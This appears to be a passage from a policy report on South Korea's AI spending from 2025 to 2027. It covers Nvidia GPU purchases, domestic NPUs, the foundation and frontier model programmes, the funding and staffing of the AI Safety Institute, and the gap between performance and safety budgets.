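All the GPUs in the 2025 purchase came from Nvidia, and the 2027 purchase would be for a single generation of its chips. This dependence affects delivery times as well as price. On 8 June 2026, the day the ministry named its new hosts, Bae met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and asked for early delivery of Vera Rubin, a request reported in 이데일리's *배경훈 “엔비디아 베라루빈 GPU 조기 공급 요청”…AI 팩토리 협력 확대* (2026). Full-scale supply of the new chips began only around September, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 엔비디아 베라 루빈 서버 경쟁 막 올랐다…韓도 도입 채비*.

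Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI make NPUs, the AI chips that Ahn Cheol-soo had wanted the supplementary budget to pay for. These chips are weakest at training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data, and better suited to inference, when a finished model answers users. A country that wants to build its own large models therefore can't yet replace its Nvidia GPUs with them.

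Because of that weakness, the research evaluator KISTEP cut the ministry's proposed budget for K-Cloud from 940.5 billion won to 403.1 billion. K-Cloud is a project to develop data centers that run on Korean chips. The ministry hoped these centers would use a tenth of the energy of a GPU data center and be more than twice as efficient in training. KISTEP did this in a preliminary feasibility study, which large projects had to pass before they could enter the budget. The Assembly and its committee had no part in the cut.

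KISTEP found that the ministry had no plan for obtaining chips able to train models, and little evidence that Rebellions' and FuriosaAI's products could do it. It also doubted the private funding, because 63 companies had said they wanted to take part but none had committed money in writing. KISTEP lowered the private contribution from 141.1 billion won to 60.4 billion, and the state's from 799.4 billion to 342.7 billion. The Asia Business Daily's *"Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy"...57% Budget Cut for Domestic AI Semiconductor Project* quoted Cho Sung-bae, a computer scientist at Yonsei University, who thought a competitive data center using only Korean chips was unrealistic for now. These are good reasons to doubt the original project, but they are less relevant to whether Korean chips can handle inference.

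The ministry has responded by finding work that the chips can already do. In its 2025 supplementary budget proposal, it sought to raise spending on trials of Korean AI chips from 29.8 billion won to 75.2 billion. It also considered requiring companies that bid to host state GPUs to buy some Korean NPUs. In September 2026 the government announced that it would run civil servants' AI tools on Korean NPUs and compare their cost and performance with GPUs, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. That trial should be more useful than another quota, because an office chatbot depends almost entirely on inference.

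### Electricity

The National AI Computing Center has to wait for a new building and a new grid connection, delays the ministry avoided in 2025 by using existing data centers. A large new data center in South Korea normally needs an assessment of its effect on the power system, and the government has tried to steer such projects away from the crowded Seoul area.

In April 2025 the ministries said they would consider easier assessments for AI data centers outside that area. The Assembly went further on 7 May 2026, when it passed a special law for the industry that exempts some of them, below a certain size, from the assessment. Lawmakers were more cautious about letting data centers buy electricity directly from generators, and after a dispute they limited the law's special rules on such contracts to renewable power. The limit suits a site like Haenam, which has plenty of land for solar panels,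 but a data center that runs day and night also needs power when the sun isn't shining.

### The 3.85 trillion won request for 2027

In July 2026 the ministry planned to spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for 2027, according to 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인*. The government's September bill put the sum at 3.85 trillion won, about two-fifths of the ministry's AI budget for the year, and described the chips as "Vera Rubin-class".

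| Purchase | Money (trillion won) | GPUs | Average cost per GPU (million won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all GPUs | 1.46 | 13,136 | 111 |
| 2025, state's GPUs only | 1.46 | 10,456 | 140 |
| 2026 | about 2 | 10,000 | about 200 |
| 2027, government bill | 3.85 | 10,000 | 385 |

The average cost per GPU in the 2027 bill is nearly three times the higher figure for 2025. Much of the increase reflects more powerful chips, so 10,000 GPUs bought in 2027 would give the state far more computing power than the same number bought in 2025. A target of 50,000 GPUs is therefore a poor measure of progress, since the ministry could reach it sooner by buying older, cheaper models.

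The Assembly's final figure for the GPU purchase is less certain because the published totals don't list the GPUs separately. The 3.85 trillion won is the government's request, not a confirmed final amount. The ministry's AI spending stayed at about 9.4 trillion won, however, so any large cut to the GPUs would have required a similar increase for its other AI projects. After the vote on 2 December 2026, Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that negotiators had sent disputed projects to a smaller group that kept no minutes, and that the floor leaders of the two main parties had then settled the budget in private, according to 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*.

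## Money for Korean AI models and for AI safety

The ministry also pays Korean companies to build their own AI models and funds a small institute that tests AI for risks. In April 2025 the government asked for 193.6 billion won for the model project. Its 2027 budget bill included about 4.7 trillion won for a much more ambitious model programme and 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust.

### How the independent foundation model project works

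A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses, such as chatbots or translation. In the independent foundation model project, Korean teams compete for state support to build one, and the ministry eliminates teams in stages. Most of the support comes as GPUs, with smaller sums for data and staff.

The 2025 base budget had no money for the project. It first appeared in that April's supplementary proposal under the working title "World Best LLM", after the large language models that run chatbots. 관계부처 합동 give this breakdown:

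| Purpose | Government's request (billion won) |
|---|---|
| Renting 2,000 GPUs | 157.6 |
| Data | 30.0 |
| Recruiting researchers from abroad | 5.0 |
| Running costs | 1.0 |
| Total | 193.6 |

The ministry planned to choose up to five teams in an open competition and support them for up to three years. A yearly evaluation would determine which teams stayed. Teams would pay part of the cost, but the ministry wanted to keep that share low and vary it by a company's size and whether it released its model openly.

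The data money would pay for new datasets and for joint purchases of copyrighted material. If a team recruited researchers from abroad, the state would match its spending on their pay, living costs and research, up to 2 billion won a year per team.

By December 2025, five teams led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research were building models. The ministry wanted a model among the world's ten best by the second half of 2026 and planned to release the models as open source, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. By July 2026, Naver Cloud and NC AI were no longer taking part, and a smaller company, Motif Technologies, had joined.

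The project's cost in 2026 is less clear than the 2025 request. The teams' share of state-owned GPUs, about 3,000, is worth about 420 billion won at the average price the state paid in 2025. The state bought these GPUs with the 2025 supplementary budget and they will last for several years, so a figure for the project's 2026 cash budget would leave out most of what the teams received.

### Independence, results and thin support

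The April 2025 plan used the word "independent" without defining it. President Lee raised a similar question at the ministry's December briefing, asking whether the goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or "sovereign AI itself", meaning AI under the country's own control.

The answer affects how strict the project's rules need to be. If a company only needs its service to keep running after a foreign government cuts off access, it could adapt an open foreign model, which it can download and keep. Training a model from scratch matters more if foreign developers stop publishing new open models. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon warned in July 2026 that China might stop releasing them, The Korea Times reported. Even a model trained from scratch in South Korea would depend on Nvidia's chips.

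The plan also gave no scoring rules for the yearly evaluation, so the ministry could set them later. At the Science and ICT Committee's audit on 6 October 2026, Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party said the project had produced far too little for the publicity it had received. He added that some people feared an "AI Daejang-dong", a reference to a property scandal in Seongnam from when President Lee was the city's mayor. Lee has denied wrongdoing in that case.

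Bae replied that the second evaluation had confirmed South Korea as the world's third AI power, and that the project was building an industry because many startups were taking part. He said teams in the third round would aim for models close to the open models used worldwide. 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"* reported the exchange. Bae's ranking was for the country, whereas the ministry's 2025 goal was a top-ten model. His aim for the third round is also harder to check than a place in a ranking.

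The project has produced some results. In May 2026 the ministry began using Upstage's Solar Open model in the government's review of research spending, which takes place before the budget goes to the Assembly. The model helps 166 outside experts and their staff find similar projects and draft reports. One expert said he had worked until 2 a.m. the year before and finished much faster with the model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government R&D Budget Review Led by AI with Upstage Participation* (2026). The ministry chose Solar Open because it could run on limited computing power. Its low computing needs make it useful for office work, but finding and summarising documents is an easy test for a model meant to compete with the world's best.

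Critics also argued that the ministry had spread its support too thinly, and Bae's own figures support this. In July 2026 he said developers were each getting the equivalent of about 500 to 735 GPUs. He estimated that a model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest American models, would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Under the original plan, five teams sharing 2,000 rented GPUs would have averaged 400 each.

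The project was too small to produce a frontier model, one that can compete with the most capable in the world, however the ministry divided the GPUs. If the ministry had dropped teams sooner and given all 3,000 of the project's state-owned GPUs to one team, that team would still have had less than a third of the number Bae thought necessary, and older chips. The ministry would also have had to pick a winner before seeing what the teams could do.

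### The frontier model programme

The ministry had planned to cut the four remaining teams to three in August 2026 and two by the end of the year, then give each finalist 2,000 GPUs in 2027. In July, however, a ministry official said it was reconsidering whether to divide resources among several companies, and how to link the project to a new frontier programme. The US government had recently blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a time, and officials took this as a warning about relying on foreign models, according to Kim and Han (2026), in *Government*.

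On 2 July the ministry and the budget ministry said they had not yet settled the programme's funding. Two months later, the cabinet approved a 2027 bill that included 3.85 trillion won for GPUs, 800 billion for data and 25 billion for training AI specialists. The total is 4.675 trillion, which Park gave as 4.6 trillion and President Lee as 4.7 trillion, the figure in Stan (2026), *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*.

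GPUs make up 82% of the total. The money for data is almost 27 times what the government requested for the model project in April 2025. That money would buy about a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model learns from, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. 서 also reported that the ministry expected to link the two programmes after the model project's third evaluation in early 2027.

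Bae told the October audit that the model project would continue toward its existing goals. He said the frontier programme was added because AI had advanced faster than the ministry expected. He wanted a frontier model for scientific problems and cybersecurity. At a second audit on 23 October, he again argued that specialised security models would not be enough against hackers using AI, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프런티어 모델 개발 필요성도 있다"…AI 해킹 대응·부처 협력 강화*.

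The People Power Party objected mainly to how the government had decided to spend so much. On 6 October, Park asked who had approved the 4.6 trillion won, which he said the government would invest as equity, and demanded records of the meetings. Bae said he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office. He said it was still at the stage of developing ideas and that officials had not finished some of the minutes. When Park asked again, Bae said he would first have to consult the other ministries and the president's office. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* reported the exchange.

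Park's demand was reasonable. The bill had been before the Assembly for about a month by then, and the ministry was already seeking nearly half of its AI budget for a programme still at the ideas stage. Bae fairly argued that AI was changing quickly, but that doesn't explain why he couldn't provide a record of the decision. Members questioned him about the programme's origins for most of the 23 October audit, where he said it had not been a presidential instruction, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*.

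The dispute did not noticeably reduce the money. The ministry said after the vote that the final 2027 budget has 4.6 trillion won for the programme. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, also reported that some people in industry and universities worried that large projects would crowd out capable smaller companies, the opposite of the complaint about spreading support too thinly. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wanted the ministry to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories.

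### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, a week after the Science and ICT Committee voted on the 2025 budget. It studies AI risks and tests models, but it can't license a model or stop its release. It gives evidence to companies and the government, which make those decisions. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, described its work in 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*.

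The institute has tested models from the independent foundation model project and took part in safety checks before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly started using AI. Tests in Korean matter because a model can give safe answers in English but unsafe ones in Korean. The institute has also worked with a Singaporean research body on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software.

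Kim's biggest difficulty is getting access to new models before their release. He said companies don't usually offer the institute this access, and he wants diplomacy and new rules to help. The ministry has more influence over the teams in its model project, since it could make safety tests a condition of providing their GPUs.

The government set up the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded research body, with an office in the Pangyo technology district south of Seoul, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. It started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* noted that the British institute already had about 130 staff.

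*AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports that the institute had only six people doing technical evaluations in September 2026. The figure was released by Lee Jung-heon, the committee member who had called for bold investment in AI infrastructure two years earlier. *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (이데일리, 2026) gives comparable numbers of 200 for Britain and 34 for the United States, and reports that the Korean institute also had much less money and computing power. The British figure may cover a wider range of staff, but the Korean team is also much smaller than the American one.

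The institute's own budget is less clear. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Kim expected a sharp increase for 2026, which he planned to spend on more testing and on partnerships with groups such as the American company Scale AI. The Assembly had not yet reviewed the 2026 budget, so any credit for the expected increase belongs to the government, not the committee.

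The institute's own budget was probably well below 20 billion won in 2026. The ministry's total spending on safety and trust that year was about 20 billion won, calculated from figures that Democratic Party committee member Lee Joo-hee released. This category covers safety testing, so it probably includes the institute, but it also pays for other work.

The largest AI increases that the committee sought for 2025 did not include one for the institute. The cuts-only budget would have excluded any smaller increase it requested. The interim count for 2026 doesn't show whether members requested more money for the institute.

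Kim's plans will cost more. Testing an agent takes more time and computing power than checking answers to set questions, because the institute has to run the agent repeatedly and watch what it does. He has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could run risky tests without endangering other systems. The institute also plans to open a website for reports of AI harm, possibly in early 2027.

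### The 224 to 1 ratio

*AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports Lee Joo-hee's analysis of the ministry's AI spending. In the 2027 budget bill, she counted 6.149 trillion won for performance and infrastructure, or 65% of the ministry's AI budget, and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, or 0.3%. The ratio was 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024.

Her first category covers model development, computing and data. The second covers safety tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and work on deepfakes, ethics and the social effects of AI. The ministry classed none of its 2023 spending as safety and trust.

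Lee put growth from 2026 to 2027 at 116% for performance and infrastructure and 36% for safety and trust. The 2026 figures in the table are the 2027 amounts divided by 2.16 and 1.36. The last column excludes the main GPU purchase, on the assumption that the whole 2026 purchase, worth about 2 trillion won, was in the performance and infrastructure category.

| Year | Performance and infrastructure | Safety and trust | Ratio | Ratio without GPU purchase (derived) |
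|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | | 36 to 1 | |
| 2026 (derived) | 2.85 trillion won | 20.1 billion won | 141 to 1 | about 42 to 1 |
| 2027 bill | 6.149 trillion won | 27.4 billion won | 224 to 1 | 84 to 1 |

GPUs have the largest effect on the ratio because training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips, while safety testing mostly takes skilled people and far fewer chips. The 3.85 trillion won GPU purchase for 2027 is 140 times the safety budget. GPUs probably account for most of the rise in the ratio by 2026, but only part of the rise from 2026 to 2027. Without them, the ratio still doubles in that year, partly because of the 800 billion won for data.

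The ratio doesn't show how much safety work would be enough. It also leaves out some of that work, since GPUs lent to the institute for testing would probably count as infrastructure. The shortage of evaluators is a more direct sign of a problem. The 2027 safety and trust budget would pay for only about 70 GPUs at the price in the bill, but it could employ many more evaluators.

Cybersecurity is mostly a separate expense. The ministry budgeted 79.1 billion won for preventing and responding to hacking in 2026, slightly less than in 2025 and about four times the derived figure for safety and trust. Lee Hoon-ki, another Democrat on the committee, found that the hacking budget had fallen from the equivalent of 5.6% of the ministry's AI budget in 2024 to 1.6% in 2026, according to *과기정통부, AI 예산 5조…해킹 대응 예산은 고작 1.6%* (강, 2026).

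Lee Joo-hee also found that the 2027 bill had no money to run a new center that looks for security flaws. The ministry had requested the money, but the government left it out when it set its spending priorities. At the 6 October audit, Bae said he would try to secure it if the Assembly took an interest, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*. His support gave the committee a better chance than usual of getting the government's consent for an increase.

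Lee raised the wider safety budget at the same audit, asking whether the government was pressing only the accelerator on AI. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). That timing left the plan little chance of affecting the 2027 budget, which the Assembly passed on 2 December.

The ministry's summary of the final budget, as 김 reported it the next day, listed the frontier programme but gave no figure for safety and no details of the December plan. The unchanged AI total doesn't show whether the Assembly changed the 27.4 billion won, because even doubling that amount would not have altered the rounded total.
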